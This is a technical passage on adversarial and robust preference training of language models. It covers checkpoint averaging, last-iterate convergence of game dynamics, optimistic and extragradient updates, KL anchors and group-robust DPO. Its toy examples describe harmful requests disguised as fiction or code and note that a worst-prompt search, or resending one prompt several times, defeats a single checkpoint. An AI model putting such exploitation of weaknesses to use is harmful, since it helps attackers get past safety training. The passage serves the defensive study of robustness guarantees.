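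Drawing a new checkpoint at random for each prompt gives every response exactly its average probability, so the developer is playing the strategy in the theorem. The attacker must write the prompt without knowing which checkpoint will be drawn. A developer who draws one checkpoint at random and ships it to everybody loses the guarantee, because attackers can then study that checkpoint. The relevant measure is then the mean of the checkpoints' separate gaps, which is above 0.6 on the matching-pennies loop. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence...*, show that this mean can fall very slowly even under an optimistic version of multiplicative weights whose strategies eventually converge. For any small ε, they find a game with two actions per player in which the mean gap is still at least ε after a number of rounds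 exponential in 1/ε.

Averaging the probabilities of whole responses gives the same behaviour but takes much more computation. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and averaging the next-token probabilities equally at every step gives a different model. Suppose one checkpoint always begins "Sure" and goes on to help, while another always begins "No" and refuses. After "Sure", an equal average still gives half the weight to the second checkpoint, which never begins that way and might continue with anything. A correct average weights each checkpoint by the probability it gave to the text so far, so the second checkpoint's weight would fall to zero after "Sure".

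Averaging weights is much cheaper, since the result is a single ordinary model. Write $\ell(\theta,v)$ for the policy's loss when its weights are θ and the adversary plays $v$. If this loss is convex in θ, then for every $v$

$$\ell(\bar\theta,v)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_t\ell(\theta_t,v).$$

If the loss is convex in the weights, no adversary can cause a higher loss for the averaged weights than for the mixture of checkpoints, so the guarantee for the mixture also holds for the averaged weights. DPO with a log-linear policy meets this condition because the difference between two log-probabilities is linear in the weights and $-\log\sigma$ is convex. This is why the theorem for group-robust DPO can cover an average of parameters.

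A deep network multiplies weights in one layer by weights in the next, which destroys convexity. The smallest example has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $abz$ from an input $z$. With the weights set to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the network returns $z$, but with their average, (0, 0), it returns zero for every input. Two networks trained from the same starting point are rarely this far apart, and averaging their weights often works well in practice, but this is an empirical finding about particular networks and does not establish the inequality above.

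Averaging the weights of two checkpoints does not average their behaviour, even in a model without layers. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that a model complies with a harmful request, and two checkpoints comply 99% and 10% of the time. A random draw between them complies 54.5% of the time, while a model with the averaged weight complies about 77% of the time. If the checkpoints instead comply 90% and 1% of the time, the random draw complies 45.5% of the time and the averaged model 23%. So the averaged model can be safer or less safe than the mixture the theorem describes.

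An exponential moving average (EMA) has a further weakness. It mostly reflects the last $1/(1-\rho)$ or so steps, so it can keep cycling for as long as the players do. When players take turns in the one-number game with ησ = 0.1, an EMA with ρ = 0.9 follows an orbit 73% as large as theirs. With ρ = 0.99 the orbit is 10% as large, but playing longer doesn't shrink it further. An equal average over 1,000 steps is within about 2% of the players' starting distance from the equilibrium, and its error keeps falling with more steps.

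### Two checkpoints that each fail on half the prompts

Suppose half of all harmful requests are disguised as fiction and half as computer code. Checkpoint A refuses every request disguised as fiction and complies with every request disguised as code. Checkpoint B does the opposite. If the developer picks one of them at random for each prompt, an attack succeeds half the time whichever disguise the attacker uses. A theorem guaranteeing "at most 50% failure on any prompt" for the average policy would hold exactly. But each checkpoint alone fails on every request in one disguise, so an attacker who knows which checkpoint is running succeeds every time.

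The guaranteed failure rate can be far lower than 50%. With 100 disguises and 100 checkpoints, each of which always fails on a different disguise, the mixture fails on 1% of attempts at any prompt. Each single checkpoint also fails on 1% of a random sample of harmful prompts, so an ordinary benchmark would show no difference between a checkpoint and the mixture. Only a search for the worst prompt would find the disguise that always works against that checkpoint.

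The bound on the average is less informative about single checkpoints when there are more ways to attack. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of prompt and the mixture of checkpoints fails on each at a rate of at most ε. A checkpoint's worst failure rate is at most the sum of its rates on all the kinds, so the mean of these worst rates across checkpoints is at most $N\varepsilon$. If the kinds are prompts from five groups of users and ε = 1%, this limit is 5%, which is still informative. If an attacker can write any text, $N$ is so large that the limit is uninformative.

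The mixture is also vulnerable to persistent attackers, because the theorem bounds the failure rate per attempt and an attacker may need only one success. In the two-checkpoint case, someone who sends the same prompt five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. With 100 checkpoints, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%.

A majority vote among the checkpoints can do better than a single checkpoint drawn at random. If each checkpoint's decision on a given prompt is fixed, and fewer than half of the checkpoints fail on any one prompt, a majority vote on whether to refuse never fails. With the 100 disguises, any three of the checkpoints would be enough. Freund and Schapire apply the same game-playing algorithm to boosting, which combines many classifiers, each slightly better than guessing, into one that makes no mistakes on its training examples.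 Voting requires several model runs for each prompt, and it works only for decisions that the checkpoints can vote on. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) studies such votes over windows of 2 to 20 recent checkpoints as a way to reduce fluctuations in benchmark results.

### What averaging has done in training runs

Combining checkpoints has improved results in fine-tuning experiments. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closest to drawing a checkpoint at random in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on about 4,000 mathematics problems with a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, and saved eight checkpoints. They then spread 64 attempts at each test problem evenly over the eight instead of taking all 64 from the last. The share of problems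 with at least one correct attempt rose by more than 19 percentage points on the AIME 2024 competition, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. The accuracy of majority voting over the 64 answers rose by more than 8, 7 and 7 points on the same three tests.

Li and colleagues also report that answers flip between right and wrong during training. On OlympiadBench, the final model failed on 19% of all the problems after an earlier checkpoint had solved them. Chance alone could produce much of this, without any cycling. If each of eight checkpoints independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them solves it. The gain from spreading attempts over checkpoints isn't evidence of cycling either. Attempts spread over checkpoints with different success rates are more likely to include a success than the same number of attempts all made at the average rate, whatever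 made the rates differ.

In *GTR-Turbo*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images to play a card game in which it must build a formula equal to 24. At each update they compared the current model with one made by merging the weights of all earlier checkpoints, and the merged model played better and fluctuated less. Their merging method is more selective than a plain average because it drops small changes and then, for each weight, averages only the changes that have the dominant sign. When they used the merged model as a teacher for further training, the agent won 53.5% of games, compared with 44.5% for an earlier method that used GPT-4o as the teacher. That agent was itself a single trained model, so its score does not measure how well an average plays.

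An EMA can also help without being deployed. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses one as the reference policy in the KL penalty, which then pulls the model towards recent versions of itself. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, this change alone raised average accuracy on seven datasets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Together with a less noisy estimate of the penalty, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench from 50.8% to 53.9%.

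Their analysis also shows that such a run can oscillate without an adversary. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to its weights. If ητλ lies between ρ and 1 + ρ, the difference between the model and its moving average can change sign at every step while it shrinks. If ητλ exceeds 1 + ρ, the difference grows. In both cases, the model overshoots because the step is too large for the penalty.

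Averaging helps in supervised training too. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) equally averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from training on worked solutions. The averaged model did 5–7% better than the late checkpoint on a mathematics test when each model made several attempts per problem and a rule picked the best. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the early checkpoint restoring some variety after the late one had become accurate but repetitive.

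None of these runs had a second learner opposing the policy, so the gains cannot come from cancelling a cycle between two players. Noise is a more likely cause of the smoother results, since averaging removes part of any error that differs from one checkpoint to the next. Results from pretraining give this some support. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that merged recent checkpoints scored above the current model during a run of 25 trillion tokens, but that the advantage largely disappeared over the last 5 trillion, as the step size shrank. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested averaging on seven architectures and likewise found large reductions in training time but only mild improvements in generalization. Smaller steps leave less noise for averaging to remove. If the model were cycling, smaller steps would leave it at some point on its orbit,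 and an average over earlier full turns would still beat it.

The path of the weights is more direct evidence. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in 13 settings. The weights moved almost in straight lines. In the main run, a line explained more than 70% of the variation over time for over 70% of the weights. On a straight path at constant speed, the average of all checkpoints is the model from halfway through the run with less noise, whereas on a closed orbit it is a model that training never visited. They could also predict later models by extending the lines, and by alternating these jumps with ordinary training they matched the usual performance 6.1 times faster, which would be hard if the weights were cycling.

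Nearly straight paths may also help explain why weight averaging works so well. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on different tasks keep more of their performance when merged than models trained on examples do. All this evidence comes from training with fixed rewards, and a policy trained against a learning attacker could follow a very different path. Better average accuracy after merging also would not show that the merged model is close to equilibrium. Testing that would require training a new attacker against it.

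## Changes to the update that make the last iterate converge

Suppose the policy chooses $x$ to raise the payoff $\sigma xy$, and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. If both take plain simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, they spiral away from equilibrium. Their distance from it grows by only a fraction of about $\eta^2\sigma^2/2$ per step, so a small change to the update can reverse the drift. Researchers have tried penalising the players, letting each player predict the other's next move, and slowing one player down.

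### A penalty on the policy alone

RLHF penalises the policy for leaving its reference, while an adversary often has no penalty at all. To copy this in the one-number game, charge the policy a cost of $\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2$. Simultaneous steps become

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)x_t+\eta\sigma y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\sigma x_t,$$

and the determinant of this update is

$$1-\eta\tau+\eta^2\sigma^2.$$

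When τ is below 2σ the two eigenvalues are complex conjugates, so the determinant is their squared magnitude. The players then converge exactly when it is below 1, which means

$$\eta\sigma^2<\tau.$$

With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the threshold is τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.05 the determinant is 1.005, and players who start at distance 1 reach a distance of about 12 after 1,000 steps, compared with 145 without a penalty. At τ = 0.2 the determinant is 0.99, and the distance falls to about 0.007. The adversary also converges, although the penalty does not act on it directly, because the rotation keeps turning its displacement into displacement of the policy, which the penalty then reduces.

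Increasing the penalty speeds up convergence only to a point. The distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% a step at τ = 0.2 and by 10% at τ = 2, but by only 1% at τ = 10. Under a very strong penalty, the policy barely responds to the adversary, so little pushes the adversary back toward equilibrium.

Alternating the two players' updates relaxes the condition for convergence. The determinant becomes $1-\eta\tau$, so any positive penalty $\tau$ is enough unless the steps are very large, and the updates now converge at $\tau = 0.05$. Group-robust DPO also alternates its updates.

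A KL penalty behaves in nearly the same way. In matching pennies under multiplicative weights, it pulls the policy's log-odds towards the reference's at rate τ. Near an even mix, the game has σ = 1 in log-odds, so the condition for simultaneous steps is η < τ.

Du and Hu (2018), in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, proved a general version for players who choose lists of numbers, with a matrix $A$ in place of σ. One player's cost must be smooth and strongly convex, and the other's only smooth and convex. Simultaneous steps of suitable sizes then converge linearly, so the distance falls by at least a fixed percentage each step. The theorem also requires $A$ to have full column rank, which means that any move by the player without curvature changes the other player's incentives. Otherwise, the penalty could not damp motion in some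 directions. The permitted step sizes depend on the curvature and on $A$, which Du and Hu note may be unknown in practice.

### Where a fixed penalty leads, and how to move it

The penalised game has its own equilibrium, which usually differs from the original. Suppose the reference sits at $x=a$, so that the policy's cost is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}(x-a)^2$. The players then settle at

$$x=0,\qquad y=-\frac{\tau a}{\sigma}.$$

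The policy settles at its equilibrium strategy for the original game, but the adversary does not, because it has to offset the penalty's pull on the policy toward the reference. For example, suppose the policy plays Even in matching pennies, with a reference that plays heads 80% of the time and τ = 0.2. Even settles at 50% heads and Odd at about 43%, with a duality gap of 0.14. If the pull is too strong for the adversary to offset, the policy also moves away from its equilibrium strategy. At τ = 4, Odd always plays tails and Even still plays heads 71% of the time.

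If both players are penalized, the policy moves as well. With the adversary's reference at 0, the policy settles at $x=a\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$, which is about 4% of $a$ when σ = 1 and τ = 0.2.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study the two-sided case under the name magnetic mirror descent. If $q_t(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ against the opponent's current strategy, each player's update is

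$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\Big]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)},$$

where ρ is an anchor, which they call a magnet. It plays the part of the reference policy. They prove that if $\eta\le\tau/L^2$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change, a measure of distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1/(1+\eta\tau)$ every step. In the one-number game this measure is half the squared distance and $L=\sigma$, so the condition has the same form as the one-sided condition. The theorem asks for more than the game needs, since with both players penalised in this way they converge whenever $\eta\sigma^2<2\tau+\eta\tau^2$.

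With a fixed anchor, however, the exploitability of the final strategies stays above zero (*NashDreamer*, 2026). Lowering τ brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the original but requires smaller steps and slows convergence.

Moving the anchor avoids this trade-off. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, solve the penalised game, make its solution the new anchor, and repeat. In the one-number game with both players penalised, each round divides the distance from the original equilibrium by

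$$\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

which is about 5.1 for σ = 1 and τ = 0.2. The penalty never gets weaker, but it pulls towards a better place each time.

Perolat and colleagues extend the recurrence theorem to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker. They show that, with a suitable penalty, follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy regularizer converges exponentially in continuous time, at rate τ. They also prove that the sequence of anchors converges to an equilibrium of the original game if all its equilibria are interior, and conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. The proof assumes an exact solution in every round, which a training run can only approximate. In experiments on Leduc, a small version of poker, neural-network players reached a duality gap of 0.10 when the penalty decayed to a weight of 0.05, but diverged with some smaller final weights. With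 resets every 75,000 steps, training also worked under very strong penalties.

Sokota and colleagues separately tested an anchor that trails the current policy and a penalty that fades. In small card and board games, both versions appeared to converge to the original game's equilibrium, about as fast as or faster than counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker. *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence result for magnetic mirror descent with a changing anchor or a fading penalty. Zhang and Ba also used a moving anchor, a reference policy that follows a moving average of the model, but without an adversary.

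### Predicting the opponent's next move

The optimistic update needs no penalty. Each player assumes that the opponent's last change will repeat itself and responds to where the opponent would then be:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\sigma(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\sigma(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The extragradient update takes a trial step instead, computes gradients at the trial point, and then uses them to move from the original point:

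$$\begin{aligned}x'&=x_t+\eta\sigma y_t, & y'&=y_t-\eta\sigma x_t,\\ x_{t+1}&=x_t+\eta\sigma y', & y_{t+1}&=y_t-\eta\sigma x'.\end{aligned}$$

We can see why this damps the rotation by substituting the trial point into the final step, which gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\sigma y_t-\eta^2\sigma^2x_t,$$

and a matching equation for $y$. The new term points straight at the equilibrium. It shrinks the distance by η²σ² per step, twice the outward drift of η²σ²/2, so the spiral reverses at about its old speed. The optimistic update produces nearly the same term, because the opponent's last change is almost the same as its next one.

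With σ = 1 and η = 0.1, players who start at distance 1 are about 0.007 from equilibrium after 1,000 extragradient steps and 0.006 after 1,000 optimistic steps. The extragradient method converges for ησ < 1 and the optimistic method for ησ below about 0.58. Both converge slowly when the step is small, because the damping is proportional to η².

Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain both updates as approximations of the proximal point method, in which each player responds to where the opponent will actually be after the step:

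$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\sigma y_{t+1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\sigma x_{t+1}.$$

Each proximal step divides the distance to the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$, the same factor by which a plain step multiplies it. Resetting the anchor is the same update with step size $1/\tau$. A proximal step generally requires solving a new game, so the two approximations are useful because they need less computation. Mokhtari and colleagues show that when a full-rank square matrix replaces σ, both approximations reach accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where κ is the squared ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest.

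Modern interest in these updates came from image generators. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that in bilinear games, which include σxy, the optimistic last iterate comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\eta$ of equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to linear convergence with a step size that doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) showed that with the extragradient form, the distance to a solution falls at every step, even in games without curvature. Researchers have since applied such updates to language models, in games between competing responses and in training with safety constraints.

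The extragradient update needs two gradients per step, and for a language model, computing the second requires generating new responses from the trial model. The optimistic update reuses the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one new gradient per step and the memory to store the old one.

### Optimistic multiplicative weights with preference data

For probabilities, the same idea gives optimistic multiplicative weights,

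$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta(2q_t(a)-q_{t-1}(a))}.$$

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyse the optimistic multiplicative weights update in a game where a policy competes against itself to produce the response people prefer. The payoff is the probability that one response beats another, minus ½. Their theorem requires an equilibrium with full support, meaning one that gives every response positive probability, and ηL < ½, where η is the step size and L is the largest payoff. After a burn-in phase, the last iterate then converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game, without a regularization penalty and even if the game has many equilibria.

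During burn-in, the strategies may oscillate with little progress. This happens when the policy has settled among a few common responses while a rare one would beat them. The rare response's probability grows exponentially, but it may start very small. The bound on the length of burn-in grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, where ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the policy approaches. An earlier bound was exponential in 1/ε.

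Suppose people prefer B to C 70% of the time, C to A 70% of the time, and A to B only 51% of the time. At equilibrium, A and B are each played about 49% of the time and C about 2.4%. Here ε is C's probability, so $1/\varepsilon^6$ is nearly five billion. Chen and colleagues do not believe their bound is tight, so the actual wait could be far shorter. Still, ε can't exceed one over the number of possible responses, which is extremely small for a language model.

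The full-support condition is even harder to meet. In an equilibrium with full support, every response must win exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy, so no such equilibrium exists if even one response, such as a string of random characters, loses to all the others. The theorem could apply to a shortlist of reasonable responses, but not to all the text that a model can write.

Chen and colleagues tested the update on randomly generated preferences, with 10 responses for policies stored as tables and 100 for neural networks. With tables, the gap fell linearly in every game. With networks, the gap was noisy, but the method did best of the six they compared. Methods with a fixed penalty stopped improving at a level that depended on τ, which was 0.001. The network version of the update takes two gradient steps per round, so it loses some of its computational advantage over extragradient.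 Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test the update on language-model fine-tuning.

### Algorithms that cannot forget

Optimism guarantees that multiplicative weights eventually converges in many games, but no bound on the time can depend only on the number of actions. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a game that has two actions per player. The policy's losses are

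| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Response 2 | 0 | 1 |

for a small positive δ. At equilibrium the policy gives response 1 with probability 1/(1+δ) and the adversary uses each attack about half the time.

Early in training, the policy moves almost entirely to response 1 and the adversary to attack 2. Attack 1 is then better for the adversary, but by at most δ, so the adversary needs a number of steps proportional to 1/δ to return to an even mix. During those steps, response 1 keeps outscoring response 2 and builds up a large lead in total score. When the adversary passes the even mix, response 2 becomes the better choice, but the policy can't switch until response 2 has made up that lead. Meanwhile the adversary overshoots. The cycles eventually shrink, but the duality gap is therefore still above a fixed positive level after about 1/δ steps, however small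 δ is.

The running total of past payoffs causes the problem, not the exponential formula. Cai and colleagues prove the same result for optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader with several other regularizers, including the squared one, and conjecture that decreasing step sizes would not help. Optimistic gradient steps with projection avoid this problem because, when a player reaches the boundary, the projection discards any further push outwards, so the player can change direction as soon as the incentives change. The last-iterate gap of this method falls like $1/\sqrt T$ in every game of a given size and payoff range.

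Language models can't easily use the forgetful method, because projection needs an explicit list of the probabilities of all possible responses, which is impossible to write down. Chen and colleagues reject projection for this reason. The forgetting also matters more in a language model than in a matrix game. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, Cai and colleagues found that response 2's probability could fall below $e^{-50}$, and they needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it. A language model trained on its own samples would never produce such a response, so it would get no training signal that the response had become the better one.

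A KL penalty partly restores the discounting of old payoffs. In magnetic mirror descent, each step multiplies the influence of all earlier payoffs by 1/(1+ητ), so the policy depends mainly on roughly the last 1/(ητ) steps. This is why the method's convergence rate does not depend on the smallest probability. With a fixed anchor, however, the penalty changes the equilibrium.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, quantify the slowdown for games with a single, interior equilibrium. For small enough steps, the KL divergence from equilibrium falls at each step by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of the payoffs across each player's actions. The same quantity, with the opposite sign, drives plain multiplicative weights outwards in Cheung's proof. Near the boundary, almost all the probability is on one action, so the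 variance is tiny and the divergence barely falls. Their guaranteed rate contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in one over the smallest equilibrium probability, and they construct games in which convergence is about that slow.

The lower bound is compatible with the polynomial burn-in of Chen and colleagues. It shows that for any given number of steps, some game stays slow for that long. All those steps may fall within that game's burn-in phase, after which convergence could be much faster.

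Choosing the best checkpoint can make the gap small. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that when each player has two actions and starts with equal probability on both, the smallest gap seen in $T$ steps falls at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, up to a constant. But for any $T$, there are games in which the probabilities at every checkpoint stay far from equilibrium. To find the best checkpoint, a developer would also have to measure the gap at each one.

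### Slowing one player down

If the policy uses step size $\eta_x$ and the adversary uses $\eta_y$, the determinant of simultaneous steps without a penalty is $1+\eta_x\eta_y\sigma^2$. This is always above 1, so unequal steps alone never produce convergence, but they can make the failure harder to notice. With σ = 1, $\eta_x=0.1$ and $\eta_y=0.001$, a full turn takes about 628 steps and the orbit grows by only 5% in 1,000 steps, so a short run could look like slow improvement.

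With a penalty on the policy, the determinant is

$$1-\eta_x\tau+\eta_x\eta_y\sigma^2,$$

and the condition for convergence becomes $\eta_y\sigma^2<\tau$, as long as $\eta_x\tau$ is not too large. Only the adversary's step size appears in it. At τ = 0.05, where equal steps of 0.1 diverge, cutting the adversary's step to 0.04 is enough. Slowing the policy instead only makes the players diverge more slowly.

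The theorem of Du and Hu uses step sizes that are unequal in this direction. In the one-number game they are $\eta_x=1/\tau$ and $\eta_y=\tau/(6\sigma^2)$, so the policy moves in one step to its best reply to the adversary's last position, while the adversary takes small steps. The distance to the equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 21% a step whatever σ and τ are, compared with 0.5% for equal steps of 0.1 at τ = 0.2. In group-robust DPO, this corresponds to a small $\eta_w$ for the group weights and a policy that nearly finishes adapting to each set of weights. The two speeds are harder to separate in Liu and colleagues' shared network.

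### What noisy gradients do to each remedy

None of these remedies removes the effect of sampling noise, but they respond differently to smaller steps. Suppose each gradient again carries independent error of variance $v$. With a penalty on the policy, the typical distance from equilibrium settles near

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\eta v}{\tau-\eta\sigma^2}}.$$

For σ = 1, $v=1$ and τ = 0.2, this is 1.4 at η = 0.1 and 0.3 at η = 0.01. Smaller steps help because they reduce the noise faster than they reduce the damping.

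For optimistic and extragradient steps, the typical distance from equilibrium is about $\sqrt{2v}/\sigma$, or 1.4 in this example, *whatever the step size*. The variance that noise adds and the damping are both proportional to η², so a smaller step reduces them by the same factor. Lowering the learning rate of an optimistic method would therefore make training smoother but bring it no closer to equilibrium. Larger batches do reduce the distance, which falls to 0.14 with 100 times as many samples per step.

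Updates with a moving anchor still converge when gradients are noisy, but slowly. *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the original game at a rate of $\ln T/\sqrt T$ with exact gradients and $\ln T/T^{1/10}$ with noisy ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about a hundred steps with exact gradients and ten billion with noisy ones.

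Giving the adversary smaller steps than the policy steadies the adversary but does little to reduce the policy's own noise. With the very large policy steps of Du and Hu, the policy's typical error in the same example is at least 1/τ = 5, so their fast convergence is useful only when gradients are accurate. Du and Hu also analyse a version that reduces noise by occasionally computing the gradient on all the data, and it still converges linearly. This version suits a fixed set of comparisons better than responses sampled from a changing policy.

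| Method | Main assumptions, with exact gradients unless noted | Target | Last-iterate rate | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps with curvature on one side, Du and Hu | Smooth convex costs; full column rank; adversary's step small enough | Penalised equilibrium | Linear | One gradient per player |
| Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed anchor, Sokota and colleagues | Both players penalised; η ≤ τ/L² | Penalised equilibrium | Linear | One gradient per player |
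| Repeated anchor resets, Perolat and colleagues | All equilibria interior; each penalised game solved exactly | Original equilibrium | Convergence without a stated rate | A whole penalised game per reset |
| *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games* | Exact or noisy gradients | Original equilibrium | $\ln T/\sqrt T$ exact; $\ln T/T^{1/10}$ noisy | One gradient per player |
| Extragradient steps, Mokhtari and colleagues | Bilinear game with a square full-rank matrix | Original equilibrium | Linear | Two gradients per player |
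| Optimistic gradient steps, Cai and colleagues | Finite zero-sum game; projection onto valid probabilities | Original equilibrium | $1/\sqrt T$ | One new gradient and one stored, plus projection |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights, Chen and colleagues | Preference game with a full-support equilibrium; ηL < ½ | Original equilibrium | Linear after burn-in | One new gradient and one stored for a table; two gradients for a network |

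## Adaptive weights on groups and on safety constraints

An adversary that sets weights on groups of people or on safety rules usually has no penalty of its own, so convergence depends on what stabilizes the policy. The curvature of the groups' losses can stabilize it in group-robust DPO, and the KL penalty can in safety training.

### One step of group-robust DPO

Ramesh and colleagues start with $N$ comparisons, $N_g$ of them from group $g$. They add the group's name to each prompt to indicate whose preferences the policy should follow. Each training step then does the following.

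1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, and draw one comparison from that group.
2. Compute the current policy's loss ℓ on the comparison and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_w N\ell/N_g}$.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Move the policy's parameters against the gradient of ℓ, with step size $\eta N w_g/N_g$ and the new value of $w_g$. If the parameters leave their permitted range, move them back into it.

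After $T$ steps the algorithm returns the current parameters.

The weight update is multiplicative weights, with each group as an action. The factor $N/N_g$, which corrects for group size, lets a single draw change the weights a lot. In the five-country survey data, suppose that every country has weight 20%, that $\eta_w=0.1$, and that the policy still equals its reference, so the DPO loss is log 2 on every comparison. One draw from China then raises China's weight to 31%, although the weights should stay equal because no group is worse off than another. If the losses stayed the same for 100 steps, chance alone would typically change the ratio of China's weight to Japan's by a factor of about 11. At $\eta_w=0.01$, the factor is about 1.3. Fluctuating weights are therefore weak evidence of a contest between groups unless the weight step is small.

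The accompanying theorem assumes that the loss is convex, non-negative and bounded, that its slope is limited, and that the parameters lie in a bounded convex set. Then the expected worst-group loss of the *average* iterate exceeds the best achievable value by an amount of order $T^{-1/2}$, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many steps. But the algorithm returns the *last* iterate, which this kind of regret argument does not cover. Ramesh and colleagues also establish the conditions only for training the final layer.

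Other designs return the model that their theorem describes. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, study human rankings of several responses when the rankings may contain mistakes. Their adversary may move a fixed share of the probability from the recorded ranking to any other. The most damaging ranking orders the responses from the policy's lowest-scored to its highest, so the algorithm can find it by sorting and has no second learner to cycle with. For a fixed dataset, the algorithm returns the average of the parameters, for which they prove a $T^{-1/2}$ bound. When the policy generates the responses itself, the problem is no longer convex, and the algorithm returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step.

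### Two groups with opposite wishes

The last iterate of group-robust DPO may converge even though the theorem leaves it out. Suppose a single number θ describes the policy, and two groups have the losses

$$L_1=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,\qquad L_2=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2.$$

Group 1 prefers θ = 1 and group 2 prefers θ = −1. The policy that is best for the worst-off group is θ = 0, and the group weights that keep it there are equal.

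Let $w$ be the weight on group 1 and $u=\log\frac{w}{1-w}$ its log-odds. The gradient of the weighted loss is $\theta-(2w-1)$, and near equal weights $2w-1$ is about $u/2$. Multiplicative weights adds $\eta_w(L_1-L_2)=-2\eta_w\theta$ to $u$. If the policy and the weights update simultaneously, then near the saddle point

$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta_{t+1}\\u_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta&\eta/2\\-2\eta_w&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_t\\u_t\end{pmatrix},$$

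and the determinant is

$$1-\eta+\eta\eta_w.$$

For ordinary policy steps, this is below 1, and the players converge, exactly when $\eta_w<1$. The condition is the same as for a one-sided penalty, with the curvature of the losses in place of the penalty. If the weights move first, as in the algorithm of Ramesh and colleagues, the determinant is $1-\eta$ for any $\eta_w$. Convergence then fails only above $\eta_w=4/\eta-2$, where the weight step is so large that the policy overshoots to the opposite side each time.

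With η = 0.1, the distance from the saddle point eventually changes as follows.

| Weight step $\eta_w$ | Both at once, change per step | Weights first, change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.1%, without circling | −1.1%, without circling |
| 0.5 | −2.5% | −5.1% |
| 1 | 0 | −5.1% |
| 2 | +4.9% | −5.1% |
| 40 | +121% | +50%, switching sides every step |

The players do not circle when $\eta_w$ is below about $\eta/4$. The growth shown in the table applies only near the saddle point. Each step moves θ part of the way towards $2w-1$, so a policy that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, and the players keep oscillating within those limits.

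Suppose the two groups' losses have slopes of size $g$ with opposite signs, and both have curvature $c$. The determinants become $1-c\eta+g^2\eta\eta_w$ for simultaneous updates and $1-c\eta$ when the weights are updated first. With $c=0$ this is the one-number game, which spirals outwards under simultaneous updates and cycles forever when the weights are updated first. Cycling persists in this example only if the losses are flat or the weight step is too large.

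The DPO loss is curved, but often only slightly. Suppose the two groups disagree about a single pair of responses and the policy cannot see which group is asking. Let $h$ be the policy's log-odds between the two responses, relative to the reference. The slopes at the saddle point are τ/2 and the curvature is τ²/4, so simultaneous updates again converge for $\eta_w<1$, for any τ. But the damping can be slow. If training adjusts $h$ directly, with τ = 0.1 and both step sizes at 0.1, a full turn takes about 1,260 steps and the swings shrink by only about 15% per turn. A short run could end before it is clear whether the swings are shrinking.

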